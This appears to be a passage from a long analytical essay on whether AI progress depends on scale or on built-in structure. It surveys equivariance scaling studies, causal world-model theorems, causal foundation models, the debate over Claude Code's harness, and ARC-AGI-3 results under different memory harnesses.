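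Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation and didn't test it. The idea is plausible, since a planet pulled by two stars doesn't follow an ellipse, but the force law still applies. So far, the restriction has led to a better form of understanding but somewhat worse predictions.

### Two kinds of advantage

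For evidence about growth, we need a kind of structure that researchers have tested at many sizes. The best candidate is equivariance. A network f is equivariant to a group of transformations if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g and input x. Suppose a network predicts the forces on the atoms in a molecule, and one of them points east. If we turn the molecule a quarter-turn anticlockwise, that force should now point north. An equivariant network gets this right by design, whatever its weights. A generic network has to learn it from examples, and engineers can help by adding randomly rotated copies of the training data, which is called data augmentation. Convolution, which Sutton accepts in vision networks, builds in the corresponding rule for shifting a picture.

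Structure of this kind could help in two quite different ways. In many experiments, the error L falls with training computation C along a power law, L = F/C^γ. Structure might lower F, which reduces the error by the same factor at every budget, or it might raise the exponent γ, in which case the advantage grows. Take a generic network with F = 1 and γ = 0.25, and compare it with one that has half the F and one that has an exponent of 0.4:

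| Computation | Generic | Half the F | Exponent 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.178 | 0.089 | 0.063 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

The generic network can match the one with half the F at any budget by using 16 times as much computation, since 16^0.25 = 2. To match the one with the better exponent, it needs about 63 times as much at the middle budget and about 4,000 times as much at the largest. Sutton's advice to wait for cheaper computers is therefore reasonable if structure only lowers F, but not if it raises the exponent, because the generic network then falls further behind as budgets grow.

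### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, found a nearly constant saving. They simulated 400,000 scenes of three to ten solid objects falling and colliding. The networks received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. One network was a standard transformer, and the other was a transformer equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections.

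The equivariant network had roughly half the error of the standard transformer at every budget between 10^16 and 10^19 operations. Its exponent was 0.236, against 0.268 for the transformer, but the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap so much that the two could be equal. The fitted values imply that the advantage shrinks from a factor of about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and that the lines cross near 10^27 operations. That is a hundred million times beyond the largest experiment, so the crossing shows only that the data are consistent with Sutton's prediction, and they are also consistent with an advantage that slowly grows.

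The results for data differed from those for computation. With few examples, the equivariant network did far better than the standard transformer, but the transformer caught up when the researchers added rotated and shifted copies of the examples and trained it for thousands of passes through the data. This augmentation can therefore replace equivariance when data is scarce and computation is plentiful. Augmentation didn't help when there was so much data that the network trained on each example only once.

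There are two reasons to be careful with the factor of two. First, Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations, and networks with the same count could differ tenfold in real training time, partly because the equivariant one made poor use of the hardware. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a 16-fold saving. Second, the standard transformer also had a lot of built-in structure, only slightly less than the equivariant network. Both networks ignored the order in which the pieces of the scene were listed, and both moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved early results considerably.

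### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a larger effect in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained networks on 34 million molecular samples to predict energies and forces, which chemists otherwise calculate from quantum mechanics using a great deal of computation. They compared four designs, all of which pass messages between nearby atoms. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

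| Design | Built-in geometry | Exponent | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Richer quantities than arrows, which also turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

These very large differences contradict the idea that structure only helps small systems. They also remained when the researchers measured training time in hours instead of counting operations, so slow hardware doesn't cancel them out.

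Substitutes for built-in symmetry didn't change the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh penalised the unconstrained network for errors on rotated copies of each molecule. With five copies per molecule, this took six times as much computation, and the error still fell at the same rate. In another test, they trained on 1 percent of the data, repeated 100 times. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually began to memorise. Augmentation restored its old exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

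It is less clear that symmetry itself causes the improvement. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles, which don't change when a molecule turns, yet it did much better than EGNN, which uses vectors. Each row's design can express more detail about the arrangement of atoms than the one before. In their cleanest comparison, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the level of geometric detail within eSEN and got a better exponent, but every version of eSEN is equivariant. So the study is strong evidence that the right geometric variables improve scaling, and weaker evidence that equivariance does.

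An advocate of scale would also have chosen a different generic competitor. The researchers used a message-passing network because ordinary transformers became unstable in this task when enlarged. That network got worse with more layers, while the equivariant designs got better. Every model they trained fit on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. A well-tuned transformer a thousand times the size might scale differently.

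This may explain part of the disagreement with Brehmer and colleagues, who kept their two designs as similar as possible and found no difference in exponent. The tasks also differ. Brehmer and colleagues modelled collisions between solid objects, which are abrupt and hard to detect whichever way the scene is turned, so much of the difficulty is unrelated to symmetry. In neither study did a generic network catch up within the range measured, and both ranges end far below the training budgets of the largest language models.

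### What AlphaFold 3 took out

The best-known case on the other side is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 treated each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, and the part that assembled them was equivariant to rotations and shifts. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, replaced that part with a diffusion model, which starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step. The diffusion model works on raw coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry. Instead, the engineers trained it on randomly rotated examples.

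According to *Zatom-1* (2026), which presents a model for molecules and materials, this success turned opinion in the field against equivariance. But it isn't a controlled comparison, because AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, drugs and other molecules that aren't made of amino acids, so a description tailored to amino acids had become a hindrance. The engineers removed one assumption that was no longer useful, but they didn't leave everything to scale. The network still processes building blocks in triangles, since the distances among three points constrain one another, and it still compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives.

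In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, the blogger chaitjo suggests two reasons why that assumption was dispensable. First, the half-finished, noisy clouds in a diffusion model aren't physically meaningful structures, so exact physical symmetry matters less. Second, transformers run so efficiently on current hardware that they get through many more rounds of training on the same budget, and with enough training, generic networks often become approximately equivariant by themselves. The second reason is Sutton's argument, with the qualification that which method does better depends on which operations today's chips do fast.

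Equivariant networks can still do better in this area. *Zatom-1* reports that an equivariant counterpart of its transformer learned faster and reached higher validation scores on molecular tasks. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) takes a middle course, keeping a generic transformer but adding a training objective that makes its internal activity respond consistently when a molecule is rotated. Better consistency went along with better predictions. This seems to conflict with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment, in which a penalty did not improve the exponent. But they tried only one simple penalty, on the network's outputs, and said that others might behave differently.

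Researchers disagree about how much harder equivariance makes training. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites several reports that equivariant networks need careful tuning and are hard to train at scale, partly because engineers have fewer standard recipes for them. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) finds little clear evidence of this in realistic models and says researchers still debate whether to build equivariance in or have models learn it. If the difficulty comes mostly from a lack of recipes, it should shrink as engineers gain experience, and so should some of the advantage of generic networks.

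Average error also doesn't show whether a model conserves energy, which matters to the people who use these models. In nature, if atoms move around and return to their starting positions, the forces between them have done no net work. A network can guarantee this by predicting the energy and deriving the forces from it. A network that predicts the forces directly may have a low error and still create a little energy on every round trip, and *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* warns that this can make long simulations unstable. Chemists can train a network to predict forces directly, which takes less computation, and then switch to forces derived from the energy for a final stage of training. The finished network conserves energy, even though it learned most of what it knows without that constraint.

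### From formal to natural-language proofs

Mathematics competitions appear to fit Sutton's account more closely. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems that work in formal languages, AlphaProof and a successor to AlphaGeometry, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People first translated the problems into formal languages by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used language models that read the problems and wrote proofs in English within the students' time limit.

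| Year | System | Form of proof | Points out of 42 | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 28 | Two mathematicians, for Google DeepMind, under the contest's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Natural language | 35 | The contest's own coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | Natural language | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |

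Only Gemini's score is official. The 2024 result was one point short of a gold medal, and both 2025 scores were high enough for one.

Within a year, general language models overtook a system built around a proof checker. The table can't show that the formal language limited the earlier system, because the problems were different and the language models had another year of progress behind them. Another result from 2025 suggests that the formal language wasn't a limitation. Harmonic, a start-up, reported that its system Aristotle solved five of that year's six problems with proofs checked by Lean, as many as either language model solved.

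AlphaProof also depended on scale. It learned by attempting a vast number of formal problems, which was possible because the checker could verify which attempts had worked. The structure supplied reliable training data, and more computation made that structure more useful. The language models did not need a person to translate the problems first, but because they write their proofs in English, a person again has to read each proof to find out whether it is right.

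## Does causal knowledge have to be built in?

Designers build symmetry into an equivariant network, but a system could also get causal knowledge from experiments or from text about them. The causal hierarchy theorem leaves open whether a system needs causal knowledge at all. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to settle that question with mathematical proofs.

### What a robust agent must have learned

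*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on the state of the environment. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. The paper proves that if an agent keeps its regret low across a wide enough range of distribution shifts, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone.

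The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The shifts are interventions, which set a variable to a value or transform it, possibly only with some probability. The agent has to cope with all such changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't see.
- The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions.
- The decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the payoff. Classifying an X-ray meets this condition, but driving a car doesn't.
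- No single way of deciding is best in every environment.

The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent decides whether to spray a greenhouse against mould. Compared with doing nothing, spraying gains 1 if there is mould and loses 1 if there isn't. The agent observes neither the mould nor the humidity.

1. We tell the agent that someone has made the greenhouse humid. If humidity produces mould with probability p, spraying gains 2p − 1 on average.
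2. We then tell it that this happened only with probability q, and that otherwise someone removed all the mould. Spraying now gains q(2p − 1) − (1 − q), which simplifies to 2pq − 1.
3. We lower q from 1 until the agent stops spraying. An optimal agent switches when 2pq = 1, so p = 1/(2q). If it switches at q = 0.625, then p is 0.8.
4. We repeat this for a dry greenhouse. If the agent now switches at q = 0.833, the probability of mould is 0.6. The two probabilities differ, so humidity affects mould.

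An agent that tolerates a regret of 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656 in the humid greenhouse. We would then learn only that p lies between 0.76 and 0.84, so we could miss a weak causal link. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regrets the errors grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions.

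One might object that the assumption nearly contains the conclusion, since an agent that responds well to every intervention must somehow encode what interventions do. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent's decisions, which are all we observe, are enough to recover causal links between variables the agent never sees. This is a real result, but it requires the agent to be robust to an enormous range of shifts. They expect, but do not prove, that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned part of the causal model.

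The theorem also doesn't show that any training method produces such an agent. Without further assumptions, training on passive records can't produce one, because such records don't determine which variable causes which. This gives some support to Schölkopf and colleagues' programme of learning causal representations. But the theorem holds for any architecture, so it gives no reason to think people have to supply the causal model.

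*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the third assumption and covers agents whose actions change the environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and uses tools.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that stays in one environment but has to pursue many goals there must have learned a world model, meaning the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. They assume that the agent sees the whole state, that there are finitely many states, that each is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change.

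Again the agent's choices reveal what it has learned. Suppose it will pull a lever 100 times and must first commit to winning either at most 30 times or more than 30. A competent agent's choice indicates whether the lever pays out more than about 30 percent of the time, and changing the threshold narrows the estimate. In general, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of subgoals that the agent can pursue in sequence. Its failure rate δ is measured against the best possible agent, so at δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90 percent as often as that agent would.

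If an outcome's true probability is 0.5, the error is at most 0.105 for an agent with δ = 0.1 on sequences of 51 subgoals. The same bound holds for an agent with δ = 0.9 if it can handle sequences of 451. Even an agent that usually fails therefore needs an accurate world model for long plans. If the true probability is 0.01, however, the bound for both agents is 0.021, so they need not have learned that the outcome can happen.

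Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step and reveal nothing about these probabilities. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered world model still fell as the agents mastered longer sequences. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) allows for such uneven performance by giving a separate guarantee for each transition between states. An agent could then have a provably accurate model of one part of its environment without any guarantee for the rest, which is more consistent with a patchwork than with a single general model.

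A world model in this sense can also lack causal knowledge. Suppose pressing a button starts both a pump and a flow of water within the same time step. An agent can predict both without knowing whether the pump moves the water or the water drives the pump. The difference matters only when somebody disconnects the pump. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

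They add that their theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. Freeborn's definition also requires the agent to use its model. To check that, researchers would still have to intervene on the agent's internal activity, as they did with Othello-GPT.

### Learning causes from text

Language models learn about most causes by reading. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that these models recite causal knowledge and "cannot be causal". One of their examples is that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist could infer this from measurements taken in many places, whereas a language model can pick it up from a Wikipedia article. Zečević and colleagues think learning it from measurements can count as understanding, but merely reading the article can't.

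They grant that text differs from other data. The hierarchy theorem seems to show that no amount of observational data could teach a model about interventions, but they see a "loop hole" because text can state the missing causal assumptions outright. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the answer was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. This would explain why models are right about some causes and wrong about others, since texts also contain false claims. Confirming the conjecture would require tracing the answers to their sources in the training data, which the paper describes as infeasible or at least extremely difficult.

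The loophole is large because text can record the results of interventions. If a model learns from a report that patients randomly assigned a drug recovered more often, it has acquired interventional knowledge. Zečević and colleagues even say that a model is causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. Doctors also learn most of what they know about drugs from other people's trials. A better test of understanding, as opposed to recitation, is whether the model can use causal facts in a situation that no text describes.

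One of their own tests, now mainly of historical interest, tried this with imaginary things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". The models read which caused which and had to say whether one caused another indirectly. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers from ordinary text, so the conjecture looks too strong. However, following a chain of stated causes is simple logic, and it doesn't show that a model can discover a cause.

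Finding causes usually takes experiments, but a system can learn how to experiment without having run any. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that networks trained only on passive data could learn strategies for intervening and use them once they could act. Explanations in the training data helped. According to the paper, active training would probably produce more robust strategies, which agrees with Sutton's view that systems should learn from their own experience. A coding agent that changes one line and reruns a program is doing a small experiment. But this mostly teaches it about programs, and it still has to rely on other people's trials to learn the effects of a drug.

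### Questions with a changed premise

Most recent tests of causal reasoning in language models ask what would follow if something were different. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses computer code, so the right answer is certain. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input and doubles the result. It received 3 and returned 20. What would it have returned for 5? To answer, the model has to work backwards to find that the hidden number is 7, then forwards to get 24. The interventional version gives the hidden number, so only the forward step remains.

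| Models tested | Interventional questions | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, such as o4-mini and QwQ-32B | Nearly perfect | Under half correct |
| Models without extended reasoning, on programs with "while" loops | Over 70% for some | Mostly under 10% |

The two versions use the same programs, so unfamiliar content can't explain the drop. The models had trouble inferring the hidden variable from what had happened, which is the extra step that counterfactuals require beyond interventions in Pearl's hierarchy. The high interventional scores are evidence against pure recitation, because encyclopedias don't list the output of a particular program. But the causal structure is explicit in the code, so a model can work out the effect of an intervention just by calculating. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the gap may have narrowed.

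*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes such failures to models training only on factual data, and so learning only how answers depend on questions whose premises are true. This seems too simple, since novels, physics exercises and counterfactual histories are full of false premises. But such texts are probably much rarer than factual ones, so a model would get less practice with false premises.

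Questions about the real world are harder to mark. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 open-ended questions for *The Illusion of What If*, covering science, the humanities and social sciences, and mixtures of these. They turned each answer into a graph of events, states and mechanisms and checked how coherent the graph was. The answers often read fluently, but they left out causal steps, drifted from the changed premise, or broke into disconnected pieces. This resembles the patchwork that Freeborn describes. However, the graphs are based on what the models wrote, and people also leave out steps they consider obvious, so a missing step doesn't always mean the model doesn't know it.

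The programming test varies the type of question, but the parrot hypothesis is about whether the content is familiar. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by asking a model about altitude and temperature on Earth, then asking a question that requires the same inference about a planet where air warms with height. A model that recites would do much worse on the second question, while one that reasons from the stated causes should do about equally well on both.

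### Training on simulated causes

There is a middle course between writing a causal model by hand and hoping that a network picks one up. Engineers can train a transformer on a vast number of simulated causal systems, so that it learns to estimate effects in new data. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, do this as follows:

1. They generate a random causal model, with its own variables, causal links and noise.
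2. They run it to produce a table of passive observations.
3. They intervene in the simulation by switching a treatment on or off, and record the outcomes.
4. They show the network the observations and the details of a case, and train it to predict the outcome of the intervention.

Do-PFN's weights stay fixed after it has trained on millions of simulated models. A user gives it a new table and a treatment, and it estimates the treatment's effect without information about which variables cause which. The network has only 7.3 million parameters, and its training took 48 hours on a single graphics card.

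The choice of simulations builds in the causal knowledge. In the earlier example of two models with identical data, setting X to 1 gave Y = 1 with probability 0.9 in model A, where X causes Y, and 0.5 in model B, where a hidden coin drives both X and Y. If the training simulations contained A and B equally often, the ideal answer for a table of data from either model would be the average, 0.7. If A were three times as common as B, it would be 0.8. A larger table wouldn't change either answer.

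Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't identify every causal effect, and say that it should ideally report more uncertainty when the data leaves the effect open, as it did in their tests. CausalPFN, a similar network from the same year, relies on a stronger assumption. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) reports that CausalPFN's training simulations satisfy unconfoundedness, meaning that the table records every relevant common cause of treatment and outcome. CausalPFN would therefore give the answer for model A, 0.9, even if model B were true. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, point out that nobody can test this assumption in practice. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns more generally that estimates can be biased when the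 simulations differ from the process that produced the real data.

Simulation can also produce the outcome for the same patient both with and without the treatment, which no real dataset contains. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) proposes training on both outcomes together, because subtracting one from the other cancels the noise they share. If each outcome has a noise variance of 1, the difference between the outcomes of two unrelated patients has a noise variance of 2. If the noise in one patient's two outcomes has a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the network could learn the effect from fewer patients.

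Reports on how these networks compare with standard estimators conflict. On more than 1,000 artificial datasets, Robertson and colleagues found that Do-PFN did about as well as methods that knew the true causal links, and better than common methods that didn't. Stith and colleagues say that pretrained causal estimators match or beat leading methods trained separately for each task. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tests the networks in a "back-door" setting, where the data include all the relevant common causes, and a "front-door" setting, where a common cause is hidden but the treatment works entirely through a recorded intermediate step.

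| Method | Back-door error | Front-door error |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| CausalFM, another pretrained estimator | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| TabPFN with a doubly robust formula | 0.143 | – |
| Neural network with the front-door formula | – | 0.227 |

TabPFN is a general predictor for tables, without any causal training. When a standard formula combined its predictions into an estimate of the effect, its average error in the back-door setting was lower than that of all three causal networks, although the spread of its results overlapped with CausalPFN's. CausalPFN did much worse in the front-door setting, where its assumption is false. Do-PFN had almost the same error in both settings, as expected of a network that allows for several possible structures. It also performed better than CausalPFN when data was scarce. In the most severe test of context length,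 the amount of data the network receives, Do-PFN's back-door error rose to 0.383, while CausalPFN's rose to 0.451.

In both settings, combining an ordinary predictor with a formula that a person had chosen to fit the causal structure gave the lowest error. In the front-door setting, this choice reduced the error by 38 percent compared with Do-PFN, which worked without it. An analyst who chose the wrong structure would lose that advantage.

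## When a model uses symbolic tools, what does the understanding?

When an analyst puts a network's predictions into a causal formula, the analyst has decided which tool to use and when. In many leading systems, the network now makes that decision. A language model trained at scale writes and runs a program, searches a set of files, or submits a proof to a checker, then reads the result and continues. Advocates of hybrids and of scale both claim these systems as successes for their own approach.

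### The dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, consists of a language model and a harness, the software that manages the model's context, tools and repeated calls. The harness's source code leaked in March 2026. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, points to a file of 3,167 lines at its centre, much of it one large if–then statement with 486 branch points. He argues that Anthropic wrote this part by hand because language models are too erratic when a pattern has to be exactly right. He thinks Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic, and writes that it "isn't better because of scaling." In a post that May, Marcus (2026) put the total at 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

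These counts don't show how much the code contributes. A spreadsheet program also contains many if–then rules, but nobody attributes its user's understanding of accounting to those rules. For the hand-written code to support Marcus's claim, the system would have to be noticeably less capable with less of it.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a very simple harness in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Claude Code did better in 50.7 percent of random resamplings of the results, which is almost a tie. The comparison may not reflect normal use, because people usually check on Claude Code as it works and nobody did in these tests. The result is evidence against crediting Claude Code's half a million lines of code,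 but not against crediting tools in general, because ReAct also lets the model act on a computer.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses and found that the choice of harness changed the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the number of tokens per solved task by up to a factor of 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found larger effects on a wider range of tasks. In their data, harnesses explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did, though that ranking depends on which harnesses and models were sampled. They also found that a harness can help one model and hinder another, in which case neither the harness nor the model has a fixed share of the credit.

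Advocates of scale reply that they expect a general model to choose its own tools. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, takes this view. According to *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on a podcast interview, his team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. He describes a constant choice between writing code that might extend the model's abilities by 10 to 20 percent and waiting for the next model. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* reports his advice to keep the harness small and let the model decide the order in which it uses its tools. It also says that the product did poorly at first because the model wasn't good enough, and that the design paid off when Opus 4 arrived. This suggests that the hand-written code wasn't sufficient, though the team was also constantly rewriting it. Sutton's essay also praised search, and a chess program's search works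 on explicit symbols, so Sutton need not regard every symbolic procedure as a concession.

Critics complain that Marcus assigns credit after the fact. Engineers can always improve a large model by attaching conventional software to it, and if every such attachment makes the system a hybrid, hybrids get the credit whatever the model contributed. Marcus answers that he said explicitly in 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would have to be supplemented with symbolic methods. This fairly answers the charge that he has changed his position, but it doesn't show that scaling was unimportant, which is his stronger claim about Claude Code. The complaint also applies to his opponents, because if they count every tool a model calls as a product of scale, no tool could be evidence for hybrids.

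Each side could instead commit to a prediction about newer models. If Marcus is right, taking the tools away should still seriously hurt performance as models improve. If Cherny is right, elaborate harnesses should lose their advantage over minimal ones. Both predictions could easily turn out to be true.

### Where the system ends

Even if we could divide the credit for performance precisely, we still wouldn't know which parts of the system have the understanding. We can also try applying Freeborn's three conditions for the links between a model and its target to tools. He adds a stronger requirement, functional integration, which means that the linking routine and the learned component must form a single reliable competence, rather than the routine being an attachment whose contribution belongs to the user.

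| Component | Fixed at deployment | Runs automatically | Part of the system's competence | Functionally integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator the user operates | No | No | No | No |
| Proof checker in a fixed loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system depends on its verdicts |
| Code the model writes and runs | The interpreter is, the program isn't | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model uses it reliably |

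Suppose a shopkeeper follows a language model's instruction to multiply 37 by 24.95 and gets 923.15 from her calculator. She decided to use the calculator and could have used a different one, so the multiplication isn't part of the model's competence. The model gets credit only for identifying which numbers to multiply.

When a model works in a loop with a proof checker, by contrast, the competence belongs to the loop. Suppose the model writes a correct proof in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent. A loop that allows 50 attempts and returns only a proof that the checker accepts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 percent. The model alone would usually be wrong, and the checker alone would never produce a proof. The scope of the loop's competence depends on the links to the target, however. People translated olympiad problems into a formal language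 for AlphaProof by hand, so that step failed the second condition. By itself, the system could only prove formal statements, which is less than solving the problems as the contest set them.

The first condition is meant to exclude links that an observer adds afterwards. Taken literally, it also excludes code that a model writes to solve a particular problem, because the program didn't exist at deployment. But the system produces the program itself, before anyone knows whether the answer is right, and the procedure of writing the code, running it and reading the result is fixed. It seems reasonable to count the program as part of the system, much as we would count a person's calculations on paper.

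It is still unclear what the network contributed. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take at least 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time would complete the puzzle only about 36 percent of the time, even if it knew the rule perfectly. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, takes failures on larger towers as evidence that language models don't generalise, but those failures could also come from small slips in carrying out a rule the model knows.

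*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for a set of puzzles on which reasoning models had done badly. With these tools, models trained to reason at length beat their ordinary counterparts at every level of difficulty. A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi works for any number of discs, so a model that writes one has produced a general rule. But it may have recited that rule, since the program appears in many textbooks. A better test is to change the puzzle, for instance by allowing moves only between neighbouring pegs. Moving three discs from one end to the other then takes 26 moves instead of 7, and the textbook program no longer works. If a model writes a correct program for the new puzzle, that is much stronger evidence that it understands the puzzle. The understanding would be the network's, even though the interpreter computes all the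 moves.

Marcus describes a robot that used a symbolic planner and solved a three-block version of the puzzle 95 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the best purely neural system. He has reservations because people built the system for this purpose, and he would prefer a general one that could work out what each task needs. A model that writes its own programs comes close to that and to what Cherny wants, so on this point the two sides disagree more about what to call such a system than about how it should work.

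### The Chinese Room again

Searle's Chinese Room raises the same question about boundaries, since according to the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese, not the person in it. The room counts as one system under Freeborn's conditions because the rule book is fixed, the person applies it routinely, and neither could answer a message without the other.

The boundary conditions identify which system to examine, but they don't establish that the room understands. If the book pairs every possible message with a reply, it is a lookup table, and the room fails Freeborn's requirement that a system track its target without memorising it. If the book contains rules for keeping track of what a story describes and working out replies from that, the room could pass.

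Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the person memorises the whole book and does all the work in his head. Nothing is now outside him, but he still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. This is a good reason not to attach too much importance to whether a tool is inside or outside the model. Engineers could train a network to do an interpreter's arithmetic itself, but this wouldn't add to its understanding of the prices or distances that the numbers stand for.

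### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another.

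The Standard harness is a minimal interface shared by every company's models. With it, Astra carries forward only the visible notes it selects at each step. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it uses compaction in long conversations, replacing older material with a shorter version. Neither harness supplies a code interpreter or any knowledge of the games. The gap therefore comes mostly from the difference in memory, and it isn't evidence for or against symbolic tools.

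OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that in the official harness an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action and so had to work out the game afresh each time. Its oldest moves also dropped out of view. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the effect on Astra was similar. These are ARC Prize's results for Astra on the semi-private games, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

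| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The paired figures are 62.7 and 98.6 percent at maximum effort, and 54.8 and 99.9 percent at high effort. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more of its working into the notes, which this harness does keep.

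TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also corrects a widely circulated comparison, including in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9 percent in the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

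TNW's headline is exaggerated, though, because the 99.9 percent score required both the newer model and the better memory. The adapter can't play a game by itself, and it mostly preserves the model's own work. Good memory doesn't guarantee a high score either. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent on public games that seem, if anything, easier.

ARC Prize concluded that the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize will report results from both harnesses from now on. It calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games are narrow and have fixed rules and definite goals.

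We can't use Freeborn's conditions to decide which figure is the true one. Both harnesses are fixed in advance and run automatically, so each forms a system with the network. The adapter is arguably better integrated, since OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning. The adapter's figure is also more relevant to what the deployed product can do. Neither figure measures the understanding of the network alone. The lower one also depends on how well the model selects its notes, because a model that forgets a correct theory of the game will look like one that never had it.

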